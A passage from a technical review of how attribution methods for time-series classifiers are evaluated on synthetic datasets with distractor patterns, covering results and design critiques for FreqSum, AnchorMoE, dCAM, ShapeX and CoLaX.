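| Random ranking | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.407 |

Shapley sampling came first on every network, though it tied with Gradient SHAP on the transformer. It is also the slowest of the six methods. The network mattered about as much as the method. One method scored 0.943 on the transformer but only 0.554 on the Bi-LSTM. Some of this gap may come from how the networks respond to noise, since the random ranking also did better on the transformer.

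KernelShap scored below the random ranking on both the transformer and the Bi-LSTM, and only just above it on the CNN. The paper's table contradicts the claim in its discussion that overwriting the top-ranked steps systematically causes a larger fall than overwriting random ones. KernelShap probably failed because each series has 3,000 values, and a regression on far fewer random combinations than that gives estimates that are mostly noise.

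The transformer's high scores depend partly on how it responds to the noise, as well as on the information it has lost. A two-class network with no evidence should return a probability of about 50%, a fall of at most one half. An area of 0.943 means that the output fell much further, so the noise must usually have made the transformer confident in the other class. According to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Serramazza and colleagues later extended the study's software, InterpretTime, to average over several ways of overwriting the series and to overwrite it in chunks.

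These numbers don't measure how much credit the square waves received. The two sine bursts fill 200 of the 3,000 values. Suppose two maps both rank those 200 first, but one gives the square waves no credit and the other scores them only slightly below the bursts. The two maps would get nearly the same area, because the output has already fallen by the time the noise reaches the square waves. A low area is also ambiguous, because the misplaced credit could be on the square waves or on the slow background. Noise on a square wave might even change the output, if it hides the jumps that the network uses to recognize and reject the wave.

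Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the scores are meaningful, or only their order. If the sizes are meaningful, overwriting the top-ranked values that hold half of a map's positive score should cause half of the fall from overwriting all positively scored values. None of the six methods behaved this way, and Turbé and colleagues conclude that the scores act more as a ranking. A distractor share of 30% would therefore not mean that the distractor supplied 30% of the evidence.

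### Scoring maps against the known positions

Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSliver*, did compare maps on FreqSum with the positions of the sine bursts. Their main aim was to test TimeSliver, a network whose structure yields an attribution map directly. It cuts the series into overlapping segments, 7 steps long for FreqSum, and describes each segment k in two ways. A convolution produces learned features Q_kj. Separately, the network sorts the values of each channel into 15 bins and records the fraction of the segment's steps that fall in each bin, Z_ki. It then combines the two and adds up the segments:

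P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki · Q_kj

A linear layer with weights w_ij turns P into the output for a class. Every step after the segments is a sum, so segment k contributes exactly Σ_ij w_ij · Z_ki · Q_kj. The map keeps the positive terms, after some rescaling.

Pandey and colleagues report these AUPRC values on FreqSum. The last column gives the normalized version, where chance is 0.

| Method | AUPRC | Normalized |
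|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| DeepLift | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| DeepLiftShap | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| TimeX++ | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| COLOR | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| KernelShap | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Attention tracing | 0.35 | 0 |
| Random | 0.35 | 0 |

KernelShap was again close to chance, as was LIME, which also fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input. Attention tracing uses a transformer's attention weights as the map, and here they carried no information about the bursts. Grad-SAM, which multiplies the same weights by gradients, came second. COLOR is a self-explaining network designed for protein sequences. The comparison omits Shapley sampling, the best method in the earlier study.

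The comparison also varies the network along with the explanation method. The two attention-based methods explain a transformer and the other post-hoc methods explain a CNN, while TimeSliver and COLOR explain their own predictions. All four networks had similar accuracy on FreqSum, between 93% and 95%, but they may have used different parts of the bursts. TimeSliver's lead could therefore come partly from its network using more of each burst, and not only from more accurate explanations.

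The random score of 0.35 should match the fraction of the input that the mask covers. Allowing for overlap, two 100-step bursts at random times cover an average of 177 of the 500 steps, or 35%. If the mask also recorded the channel, it would cover only 200 of 3,000 values, or 7%. So the mask marks time steps regardless of channel, and credit given to a square wave counts as correct at any time step where another channel contains a sine burst. The published recipe doesn't give the length of the square waves, but if they last 100 steps like the sine bursts and also start at random times, about 40% of an average square wave falls inside the mask.

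Under the same assumption, a detector that scored every inserted pattern equally, like Map 4 in the scoring example, would have an AUPRC of roughly 0.65. Grad-SAM, Grad-CAM, DeepLift and integrated gradients all score near or below this level. A map that covers only part of each sine burst and puts the rest of its score on the background could have the same AUPRC, so these methods don't necessarily highlight square waves. But their scores give no evidence that they can distinguish the class feature from the distractor.

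TimeSliver's 0.94 does give such evidence, because a map can only score that high by ranking nearly all of the masked steps above the rest, including steps where only a square wave is present. One of the paper's experiments suggests why it succeeds. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the bins with a projection of the raw values, AUPRC fell from 0.94 to 0.66, about the level of the crude detector, while accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. They argue that with raw values, irrelevant stretches of the signal can receive credit because their values are large. A square wave is an obvious candidate, since it is always at full amplitude. The bins may also make the shapes easier to tell apart, because a short piece of a square wave stays in one or two bins while a sine passes through several.

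Even an AUPRC of 0.94 doesn't determine the distractor share, since AUPRC depends only on the ranking. Neither study reports that share, and no other study of FreqSum appears to. It would not be hard to calculate, because the generator sets the position of each square wave, and Turbé and colleagues have published the data and the trained networks. The calculation would mainly need to keep the channels separate, so that a square wave and a sine burst at the same moment aren't counted as one.

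Another solution is to separate overlapping signals by frequency. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) uses maps that score each combination of time and frequency. Its synthetic dataset has 12 classes based on telephone keypad tones and includes spurious tones of random strength at random times. In an example series, the paper's own method, XACT, highlights none of the spurious tones and is much more exact than LRP and another frequency-based method, FreqRISE. One example is weak evidence, but such a map could show when a distractor receives credit, which a map over time alone would hide.

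### A version without the square waves

Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, say they use the same synthetic dataset but describe it differently. Their series have four channels, each with a slow sine wave, and two high-frequency sine bursts whose frequencies again must sum to at least 60 for one of the classes. They mention no square waves in their description.

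Without the square waves, the main difficulty disappears. Every burst is now part of the class feature, so the imaginary classifier that can't tell a sine from a square wave would reach 100% accuracy instead of 78%, and the crude detector would produce a perfect map. A method can still fail by scattering its scores over the slow waves, but it can't credit the wrong burst. Results from this version therefore don't show how a method treats distractors, even though the task and the threshold are the same.

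The variant shows that a method with a respectable average can be useless for a particular series. When Wei and colleagues overwrote the 15% of values that DeepSHAP (their name for DeepLiftShap) ranked highest, the output fell by 0.66 on average. In two of the four series they show, the top-ranked values cluster in the bursts and the output falls sharply, but in the other two these values are spread over the whole series and the output barely changes. Part of the variation may come from the classifier, since a series close to the threshold of 60 is easier to push into the other class. When they trained the transformer to give less confident outputs near the threshold, the falls became more consistent, but the methods' relative performance stayed the same. KernelSHAP produced the smallest average fall for all three types of network.

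## Strong patterns unrelated to the label: one distractor against three

The number of square waves in FreqSum varies from series to series, but neither of its main evaluations checks whether attribution maps get worse as the number rises. Xie and colleagues come closer to testing this by using one dataset with a single distractor per series and another with three. They wanted to compare AnchorMoE, a classifier they designed to produce its own attribution map, with post-hoc methods. Most methods' maps were somewhat less accurate with three distractors, but those of two post-hoc methods were not.

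### The two distractor datasets

Each series has 128 time steps and four channels of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18, and belongs to one of three classes. The generator adds two class features, each 16 steps long, in channels that depend on the class. Their shapes include sine waves, square waves, triangles and smooth bumps. It then adds one or three strong patterns that don't depend on the label. The mask covers only the class features.

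For each dataset, Xie and colleagues trained on 900 series and scored the maps of up to 120 correctly classified test series. They repeated this with three random seeds.

Huang and colleagues describe TimeX as training a second model to mimic the classifier. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) introduces FIT, which scores an observation by how much it contributes to a shift in the classifier's predicted probabilities, compared with a counterfactual in which the classifier doesn't receive the other features.

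These are the AUPRC values, with standard deviations over the three seeds:

| Method | One distractor | Three distractors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnchorMoE | 0.799 ± 0.018 | 0.746 ± 0.006 | −0.053 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.734 ± 0.012 | 0.657 ± 0.020 | −0.077 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.676 ± 0.010 | 0.626 ± 0.007 | −0.050 |
| FIT | 0.578 ± 0.015 | 0.589 ± 0.006 | +0.011 |
| Input times gradient | 0.573 ± 0.022 | 0.552 ± 0.033 | −0.021 |
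| TimeX | 0.555 ± 0.010 | 0.521 ± 0.020 | −0.034 |
| Plain gradient | 0.512 ± 0.024 | 0.492 ± 0.037 | −0.020 |
| Dynamask | 0.469 ± 0.017 | 0.489 ± 0.022 | +0.020 |
| Random | 0.392 ± 0.018 | 0.396 ± 0.005 | +0.004 |

Integrated gradients was the best post-hoc method on both datasets, but its score fell the most when the number of distractors rose from one to three. FIT and Dynamask improved slightly, but by about as much as scores vary between seeds, so their gains don't suggest that extra distractors help. The slight losses of the plain gradient and input times gradient are also within that variation.

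FIT and Dynamask both measure how the prediction changes when part of the input is hidden or altered, so they don't rate a pattern as important just because it is tall. That could explain why their scores held steady. But Dynamask also started with the lowest score, so it had the least room to fall. Its small masks may leave out much of a class feature, which lowers AUPRC with or without distractors.

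Xie and colleagues also tested DeepLift, but its scores and their standard deviations equal those of input times gradient to three decimals on every dataset in the paper. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLift multiplies the difference between input and baseline by a modified gradient, in which the ratio (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) replaces the slope of each activation function f. Here z is a neuron's input for the series and z̄ is its input for the baseline. With a zero baseline, no bias terms and ReLU activations (which turn negative values into zero), this ratio is the same as the ordinary slope. Few networks meet all three conditions, so the software may have used ordinary gradients. Whatever the cause, the comparison contains seven distinct post-hoc methods rather than eight.

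### What a simple pattern detector would score

The two class features cover 32 of the 128 steps, or 25%, but the random map scores 0.39. This is probably because Xie and colleagues score patches, the short segments into which AnchorMoE divides a series, and count a patch as correct if it contains any part of a class feature. They don't give the patch length for these datasets, but 8 steps would fit the score. A 16-step feature usually touches three 8-step patches, so two features would take up 6 of the 16 patches, or 37.5%. In a related dataset, the only class feature covers 12.5% of the steps, but a random map's precision at K is similarly inflated, at 19%.

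These numbers are enough to estimate the AUPRC of a crude detector that scores every inserted pattern equally. If distractors are also 16 steps long and no two patterns overlap in time, its AUPRC is about 0.67 with one distractor, because two of the three patterns are class features. With three distractors it is about 0.40, which is no better than chance. If patterns in different channels can overlap at random, the figures are roughly 0.76 and 0.56.

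The detector loses at least half of its lead over a random map when the number of distractors rises from one to three, while every method in the table kept at least three quarters. This suggests that even the low-scoring maps distinguish class features from distractors to some extent. A detector that ranked the strong distractors above the class features would do worse, scoring about 0.45 with one distractor and 0.23 with three, without overlap. No method scored close to 0.23.

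The scores don't show how much credit the distractors received, though. A classifier might use only one of the two features to recognize the class. A correct map would then rank that feature's patches first and the rest in no particular order, for an AUPRC of about 0.76. Integrated gradients scored 0.734 with one distractor. That score could come from a nearly perfect map of a classifier that uses one feature, or from a map that highlights both features and the distractor. The distractor share would help distinguish the two cases, but Xie and colleagues don't report it.

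### The missing control

There is also no matched dataset without distractors, so the loss from adding the first distractor is unknown, and it might be larger than the loss from one to three. Since each dataset has its own trained classifier, part of any change could come from the classifier. Three distractors may make the task harder to learn, and Xie and colleagues don't report accuracy on the synthetic data. Scoring only correctly classified series helps, but with three classes, random guesses are still right a third of the time.

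Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used better controls in a study of images. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, which made the watermark a distractor. The third version had no watermarks. They then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark, and divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score over the whole image.

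For all five attribution methods and all three kinds of training, this ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. Whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images explained only 2% to 3%, so the maps hardly reflected the training, even though the networks differed a great deal. On balanced test images, the confounded networks' AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks one class above the other, fell from 0.92 to 0.79, while the balanced networks stayed at 0.89.

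Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuous image structure affects the scores much more than what the network has learned does. This is stronger evidence against attribution maps than anything in the AnchorMoE paper, but it doesn't contradict the estimates above, because a watermark can get twice the average score and still rank below the animal's face. The watermark may also cover part of the animal, in which case processing it could help even a network trained on balanced images. A similar control for time series would be to generate each test series twice, with the same noise and class features but with distractors in only one copy.

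### How AnchorMoE computes its own map

AnchorMoE belongs to a family of classifiers that are interpretable by construction. Their output is a sum over parts of the series, so the terms of the sum can serve as the attribution map. TimeSliver is another example. An earlier one is MILLET, from Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*. In its main version, the network makes a separate class prediction ŷ_j at each of the t time steps, multiplies it by an attention weight a_j between 0 and 1, and averages the results:

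Y = (1/t) Σ_j a_j · ŷ_j

The map consists of the products a_j · ŷ_j, and computing it requires no further passes through the network.

The "MoE" in AnchorMoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each input to one or more of several small models. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, 2022) assigns each sample to a single expert. If the experts are linear, the explanation describes exactly how the model computed its prediction. AnchorMoE routes patches instead of whole series, and its experts are neural networks, so the sum over patches is exact but doesn't explain how an expert computed its score for a patch.

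For each patch p, an expert produces a score o_p for every class, and a second small network produces a reliability κ_p between 0 and 1. If each patch goes to just one expert, the output is:

u = Σ_p π_p · κ_p · o_p, where π_p = κ_p / Σ_i κ_i

When a patch has several experts, the router's weights first combine the experts' scores. The contribution of patch p is its term in the sum. Reliability enters twice, directly and through π_p, so small differences in reliability have a large effect.

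In an invented example with two patches, the experts give both the class feature and a distractor a score of 4 for the predicted class. Their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, which gives weights π of 0.75 and 0.25. The class feature contributes 0.75 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.7 and the distractor 0.25 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.3, so the distractor's share is 10%. With equal weights and no reliability scores, its share would be 50%.

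Training does not use the ground-truth masks. An extra term in the loss pushes each patch's reliability toward the size of its score for the predicted class, relative to the largest such score in the series. The network therefore learns to assign high reliability to the patches that already have the strongest scores. This suppresses noise as long as the experts respond weakly to it, but if they respond strongly to a distractor, the same term raises the distractor's reliability. Because the term uses absolute values, a patch that counts heavily against the predicted class also gets a high reliability.

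Xie and colleagues tested versions of AnchorMoE without the reliability scores, without the part that combines shape, frequency and context for each patch, and without the penalty that makes experts specialize. Removing the reliability scores hurt localization on the synthetic data more than the other removals did, but only moderately affected accuracy on 18 real datasets. They conclude that without these scores, background noise contaminates the sum.

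### What an exact sum leaves open

The version of AnchorMoE without reliability scores still computes an exact sum, so its map records the arithmetic as correctly as the full version's. It scores lower because the network gives more weight to patches outside the mask. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful but poorly grounded model will accurately show its reliance on background noise.

Early and colleagues found a case of this. The convolutional layers of their networks padded the ends of each series with zeros, which created a false signal and biased the maps toward the start and end. Repeating the boundary value instead reduced the bias. The maps were useful because they exposed a fault in the model, although a localization test would have counted them as bad explanations. Relying on noise isn't always a fault. In a linear example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in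 Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the model must subtract a channel of pure noise to recover the signal.

The terms of a sum may also not be unique. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that adding a constant Δ to one term and subtracting it from another leaves the output unchanged. If every series contains exactly one distractor and one class feature, an additive classifier could give the distractor an extra Δ and the class feature Δ less. Its outputs and classification loss would stay the same, but its map would make the distractor seem to matter. Zhang and colleagues also show that when inputs are related, as with two class features that always occur together, models using different inputs can be almost equally accurate.

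AnchorMoE's contributions sum exactly to its output, but a pattern with no credit can still influence that output because the terms depend on each other. Suppose the experts in the invented example give the distractor a score of 0 instead of 4. Its contribution is then zero, but its reliability of 0.3 still gives it a quarter of the total weight. The output is 2.7 with the distractor and 3.6 without it, so the distractor lowers the classifier's confidence while receiving no credit on the map. A distractor can also alter the terms of other patches, because each patch's encoding includes a comparison with the average of all patches.

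### Which classifier the post-hoc methods explained

AnchorMoE's lead over integrated gradients is 0.065 with one distractor and 0.089 with three. Xie and colleagues attribute AnchorMoE's strong results on the synthetic data to its reliability scores, which suppress noisy patches before the network adds up the contributions, and to its combined encoding of each patch's shape, frequency and context. They don't specify which classifier the post-hoc methods explained on this data, and how to interpret the lead depends on that classifier.

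If the post-hoc methods explained AnchorMoE itself, all the maps describe the same network, and the built-in map's lead shows that it matches the mask better. If they explained another network, the lead is open to the same doubt as TimeSliver's lead on FreqSum, because integrated gradients could score lower while correctly describing a network that relied more on distractors.

New methods also often outperform existing ones in the papers that introduce them. Tonekaboni and colleagues found FIT better than the best existing methods, Early and colleagues found MILLET's explanations better than those of other well-known methods, and Huang and colleagues found the same for ShapeX. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, FIT ranks only in the middle on the distractor data. The AnchorMoE results may still be right, but a comparison by researchers with no method of their own would be more convincing.

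How the post-hoc methods compare also depends on the test. Xie and colleagues replaced time steps with training-set averages on seven real datasets. They scored each method by how much more accuracy fell when the most important steps were replaced first than when the least important were, so a higher score is better. FIT beat integrated gradients on all seven datasets. On NATOPS, FIT scored 0.238 and integrated gradients scored −0.010, about the same as a random ranking of the steps. The good results of integrated gradients on strong distractors in Gaussian noise may therefore not carry over to other data.

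### An informative offset outside the mask

The other two synthetic datasets have no distractors in the strict sense. Each Localized-Context series has one class feature and a weak offset along the whole last channel. Each Composition-Context series has the same offset and two class features, one in each half. The offset depends on the class, but the mask leaves it out. According to Xie and colleagues, Localized-Context tests whether a method identifies the compact feature instead of spreading importance over the weak context.

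| Method | Localized-Context AUPRC | Composition-Context AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| AnchorMoE | 0.584 ± 0.015 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| FIT | 0.353 ± 0.068 | 0.510 ± 0.009 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 ± 0.083 | 0.458 ± 0.110 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.241 ± 0.050 | 0.457 ± 0.073 |
| Dynamask | 0.207 ± 0.016 | 0.411 ± 0.016 |
| Random | 0.199 ± 0.009 | 0.389 ± 0.013 |
| TimeX | 0.197 ± 0.024 | 0.414 ± 0.042 |
| Input times gradient | 0.165 ± 0.015 | 0.348 ± 0.031 |
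| Plain gradient | 0.148 ± 0.010 | 0.317 ± 0.021 |

The plain gradient and input times gradient score below random on both datasets. Every method does worse on Composition-Context than on the dataset with one strong distractor, although both have two class features. Integrated gradients, for example, scores 0.458 on Composition-Context and 0.734 on the other dataset. This suggests that a weak offset lowers scores more than a strong distractor does.

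But the offset is real evidence about the class, and may be very good evidence. Averaging a channel over its 128 steps reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 0.18 to about 0.016. If the three classes had offsets 0.1 apart, which is hard to see in a plot, the average of the last channel would identify the class 99.9% of the time, as long as no other pattern disturbed that channel. Xie and colleagues don't give the actual size of the offset. A classifier could plausibly solve the task from the offset alone, and a correct map would then spread its scores over all 128 steps.

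An evenly spread map would score about as well as a random one, so an even spread doesn't explain why the gradient scored below random. The network may detect the offset mostly in quiet stretches, where no class feature interferes. Alternatively, its output may have leveled off in response to the class feature, which would make the gradient small there. The plain gradient scored above random on the two distractor datasets, whose descriptions mention no offset. This suggests that the offset contributed to the low scores, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

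The variation between seeds fits the same explanation. The standard deviation for integrated gradients is 0.083 and 0.110 on the two datasets with an offset, compared with 0.012 and 0.020 on the two with distractors. Networks trained from different seeds may rely on the offset and the class feature to different degrees, and the maps may correctly reflect this. Measuring each network's accuracy after removing the offset from the test series would help to check this explanation.

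AnchorMoE has its largest lead on Localized-Context, 0.23 above FIT, which Xie and colleagues present as a sign of its robustness. Its reliability scores favor a few patches with strong evidence over many with weak evidence, which suits a mask that contains only the compact feature. Xie and colleagues concede that the reliability gate may sometimes weaken subtle contextual cues. The offset is such a cue, and a classifier scores better against this mask if it ignores the offset.

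## Patterns that look the same but matter only in some places

Most of the distractors so far differed in shape from the class feature, like the square waves among the sine bursts in FreqSum. A look-alike distractor has the same shape as the class feature, and unless some other cue distinguishes the two, even a perfect map fails the test.

### Two bumps with nothing to separate them

Suppose every series contains two bumps at random positions. One is the class feature, which points up in class A and down in class B. The other is a distractor, which points up or down at random in both classes. The bumps are otherwise identical.

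If both bumps point up, the series must belong to class A, and if both point down, it must belong to class B. Half of all series are like this. The other half have one bump pointing each way, which favors neither class. The best possible accuracy is therefore ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. A second random bump would leave this limit unchanged, and a third would lower it to 69%.

The distractor is independent of the label, but the best classifier relies on it as much as on the class feature. In a series with two upward bumps, the probability of class A is 0.50 when neither bump is known, 0.75 when one is known and 1 when both are. Each bump adds 0.25 whether it is revealed first or second, so both have a Shapley value of 0.25 and should get equal credit. But the ground-truth mask covers only one of them, so the correct map has a relevance mass accuracy and a distractor share of 50% each, and a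 method could only beat this by luck.

An accuracy threshold would exclude this dataset. By Zhou and colleagues' argument, a classifier that reliably exceeds 75% must be using something besides the directions of the two bumps, so a fair look-alike test must include another cue. The simplest cue is the channel, but if the class feature is always in channel 1, the network can ignore the other channels without learning anything about bumps. A rule such as "the earlier bump counts" is harder, because both positions can stay random. The designer can also let the background determine which bump counts.

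The number of bumps can also determine the label, but then every bump contributes to the count, so none is a distractor. The other cues are themselves part of the evidence. For example, to establish that a bump is the earlier one, a network has to check that no bump came before it, so an explanation could correctly give some credit to the quiet stretch at the start.

### Patterns that count only when they coincide

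*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) includes an early dataset with a cue of this kind. Curves from one class of a real dataset, such as the brightness curves of stars, were joined into long series with 10 to 100 channels, and curves from another class were inserted as patterns. In the Type 2 data, both new classes contain these patterns. In class 1 they occur at different times in different channels, and in class 2 they occur at the same time in two random channels. The patterns' timing across channels therefore distinguishes the classes, which no single pattern can do.

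An ordinary class activation map cannot show this, because it has only one value per time step. The network's first layer mixes the channels, so the map can mark the moment when two patterns coincide but not the channels that contain them. To score such a map, Boniol and colleagues copied its values to every channel. With ten channels, a map that marked exactly the right moment would be right in two channels and wrong in eight, giving it an AUPRC of about 0.2.

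A network can also filter each channel separately, which gives each channel its own map. On the paper's Type 1 data, where only one class contains the patterns, this worked very well, with an AUPRC of at least 0.92 on the star curves. But such a network cannot compare channels. On Type 2 data with ten channels, its accuracy was 53%, and its maps scored about the same as random ones.

The paper's own method, dCAM, lets the network compare channels and recovers the channel afterwards:

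1. Arrange the input as a grid in which every row contains all the channels, each row in a shifted order. The filters cover a whole row at a time.
2. Compute a class activation map for each row, and repeat this for 100 random orders of the channels without retraining the network.
3. For each channel and time step, average the activation separately for every place in the order that the channel can occupy.
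4. Multiply the variance of these averages by the overall average activation at that time step.

Moving an irrelevant channel to another place barely changes the activation, so its variance is low. Moving a relevant one changes it a lot. These are the results on the star curves for an ordinary residual network and for the version adapted to dCAM:

| Channels | Ordinary network, accuracy | Ordinary map, AUPRC | Adapted network, accuracy | dCAM, AUPRC | Random map |
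|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.026 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.016 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0.55 | 0.006 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 0.56 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The ordinary map scores 0.026, far below the 0.2 it would score with perfect timing, so the missing channel information explains only part of its failure. The network behind it had barely learned the task. dCAM fails in the same way when its network's accuracy drops to 58%. Boniol and colleagues found this link between network accuracy and explanation quality across all their synthetic data, and conclude that an inaccurate network cannot be used to identify the relevant patterns.

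Type 2 data come close to a look-alike test but lack a distractor. Both coinciding patterns in class 2 belong in the mask, so a detector that marks every inserted pattern would get a perfect score on that class. Adding a third copy of the pattern at another time, in both classes, would provide the distractor.

### Four datasets of inserted motifs

Huang and colleagues removed height as a cue in two of their four datasets for testing ShapeX. All four contain motifs, which are short patterns inserted into a longer wave. The label depends on the number of motifs in the two MCC (motif count classification) datasets and on the type of motif in the two MTC (motif type classification) datasets. Each pair has the equal-height version described earlier, marked E, and a version with taller motifs, marked H. Each series has 800 steps, and each dataset has 10,000 series for training and 2,000 for testing.

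The table gives the AUPRC of each method with a transformer as the classifier. CoRTX trains a network to approximate Shapley values quickly, and WinIT measures how the prediction changes when it removes windows of the series.

| Method | MCC-E | MCC-H | MTC-E | MTC-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeX | 0.641 | 0.811 | 0.610 | 0.679 |
| CoRTX | 0.476 | 0.620 | 0.188 | 0.243 |
| TimeX | 0.369 | 0.444 | 0.248 | 0.380 |
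| TimeX++ | 0.368 | 0.639 | 0.242 | 0.390 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.363 | 0.436 | 0.147 | 0.310 |
| Dynamask | 0.325 | 0.351 | 0.139 | 0.260 |
| MILLET | 0.173 | 0.302 | 0.142 | 0.207 |
| WinIT | 0.168 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.150 |

The four scores near 0.14 on MTC-E are probably close to chance, since a single motif of 100 steps would cover 12.5% of a series. The MILLET row is hard to interpret because MILLET explains its own predictions rather than a transformer's.

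Huang and colleagues base their claim about outliers on the lower scores of TimeX and TimeX++ at equal height. Some of their examples from real data support it. In a dataset of finger-bone outlines, the two methods mostly highlighted peaks and valleys, while ShapeX highlighted the region where a growth plate shows that the bone is immature.

Almost every method in the table does worse at equal height, including ShapeX. Its AUPRC is 0.17 lower on MCC-E than on MCC-H, a larger drop than TimeX's 0.07. Integrated gradients scores less than half as much on MTC-E as on MTC-H. Only TimeX++ on the count datasets stands out, with a drop of 0.27, and that result reverses with a convolutional network. ShapeX has a large lead on every dataset, but the claim that it "remains stable across all datasets" is too strong.

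The datasets don't contain look-alike distractors either. In the count datasets every motif adds to the count, and in the type datasets the motif itself identifies the class. Huang and colleagues describe no motif that a correct map should leave blank. The equal-height versions test whether a method can find a motif in a wave of the same height, which is harder than finding a spike. A detector that found every inserted motif would pass even if it couldn't distinguish the ones that mattered from the ones that didn't.

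### How ShapeX scores whole segments

Many methods score one time step at a time, which can scatter the credit for a single pattern. ShapeX scores whole segments. It finds them with shapelets, short patterns that help to tell the classes apart:

1. Learn a small set of shapelets from labeled training series. The training loss favors shapelets that predict the label, closely match some stretch of the data and differ from one another.
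2. Slide each shapelet n along the series to be explained and compute its similarity I(t, n) to the data around each time t.
3. Convert the similarities into activations, A(t, n) = exp I(t, n) / Σ_m exp I(t, m), so that the shapelets compete for each time step.
4. For each shapelet, collect the time steps where its activation exceeds a threshold. These steps form one segment.
5. Compute each segment's Shapley value by flattening different combinations of segments into straight lines and recording the classifier's output.
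6. Divide the absolute Shapley value by the length of the segment and give the result to every step in it.

Trying every combination of segments would take too long if there were many, so ShapeX only combines a segment with others that are connected to it in time. ShapeX took 129 seconds to explain MCC-E, compared with 837 for Dynamask, 50 for integrated gradients and 13 for TimeX++.

Step 6, which divides each segment's Shapley value by the segment's length, affects the distractor share. Suppose the class feature's segment has 10 time steps, the distractor's has 40, and both have a Shapley value of 0.2. Dividing by length gives each segment half of the map's total score. If every time step received the full 0.2, the distractor would get 80% of the total just because its segment is longer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas,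 Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) tested this division on real data and found that it improved the scores in the vast majority of cases.

Step 4 creates a more serious problem when patterns look the same. Two identical bumps match the same shapelet equally well, so the paper's formula puts them in the same segment. Suppose the first bump raises the classifier's output from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second, a distractor, has no effect. As separate segments, they would have Shapley values of 0.4 and 0. As one segment, they share a value of 0.4, so the distractor gets half of the credit. The software may avoid this by splitting a segment wherever there is a gap, since drawing a straight line requires one start and one end. But the formula doesn't include such a split, and testing on the four datasets wouldn't show whether it happens.

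### How much of the map comes from the classifier

ShapeX learns its shapelets from the true labels and doesn't use the classifier it is supposed to explain until step 5. Huang and colleagues tested a version that skips this step and uses the shapelet activations themselves as the map. Its AUPRC was 0.610 on MCC-E, compared with 0.641 for the full method, and 0.579 on MTC-E, compared with 0.610. The difference was larger on MCC-H, 0.703 against 0.811. So a map made without the classifier came close to the full method and beat every other method in the table.

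Changing the shapelets lowered the AUPRC on MCC-E far more. It fell to 0.131 without the part of the loss that keeps shapelets different from one another, and to 0.183 with shapelets from ShapeFormer, an existing classifier. Most of ShapeX's success on these data therefore comes from learning which patterns go with which labels.

This also casts doubt on ShapeX's apparent robustness across classifiers. On MCC-H, ShapeX scored between 0.81 and 0.82 for all four classifiers in the study, while other methods' scores varied much more. Huang and colleagues credit this robustness to ShapeX's ability to preserve true causal relationships, but a map that depends mostly on the labels would be equally stable. If two classifiers rely on different parts of a series, a method that produces the same map for both is wrong about at least one of them.

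### Adding context

*CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) builds on ShapeX and is meant for patterns whose relevance depends on the rest of the series. Its example is a heartbeat spike, which may mean one thing during exercise and another at rest. A method that scores the spike by its shape alone can't account for this difference.

CoLaX also learns a few short patterns from labeled series. A second branch of the network summarizes the whole series and compares each part of it with a small number of learned context vectors, two in each of the main experiments. The context then adjusts the activation A(t, k) of pattern k at time t:

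A′(t, k) = w_k · A(t, k) · (1 + α · c_t)

The weight w_k lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the summary of the whole series, so the same pattern can count more in one series than in another. The signal c_t, also between 0 and 1, measures how closely the data around time t match one of the context vectors, and α sets its strength. Each unbroken stretch where A′ exceeds a threshold becomes a segment, so two copies of a motif can be separate segments, unlike in ShapeX's formula. CoLaX then computes each segment's Shapley value by flattening segments while leaving the rest of the series intact.

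In an invented example, a series contains two copies of a motif, each with an activation of 0.8. The weight w_k is 0.7 and α is 1. If c_t is 0.9 at the first copy and 0.1 at the second, the adjusted activations are 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.06 and 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.62. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first copy becomes a segment. The second gets a score of zero, even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

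Only c_t distinguishes the two copies of the motif, since w_k is the same for both. But c_t measures how well a stretch matches any of the contexts, not which one it matches, so it can't directly express a rule such as "the motif counts in a rising wave but not in a falling one."

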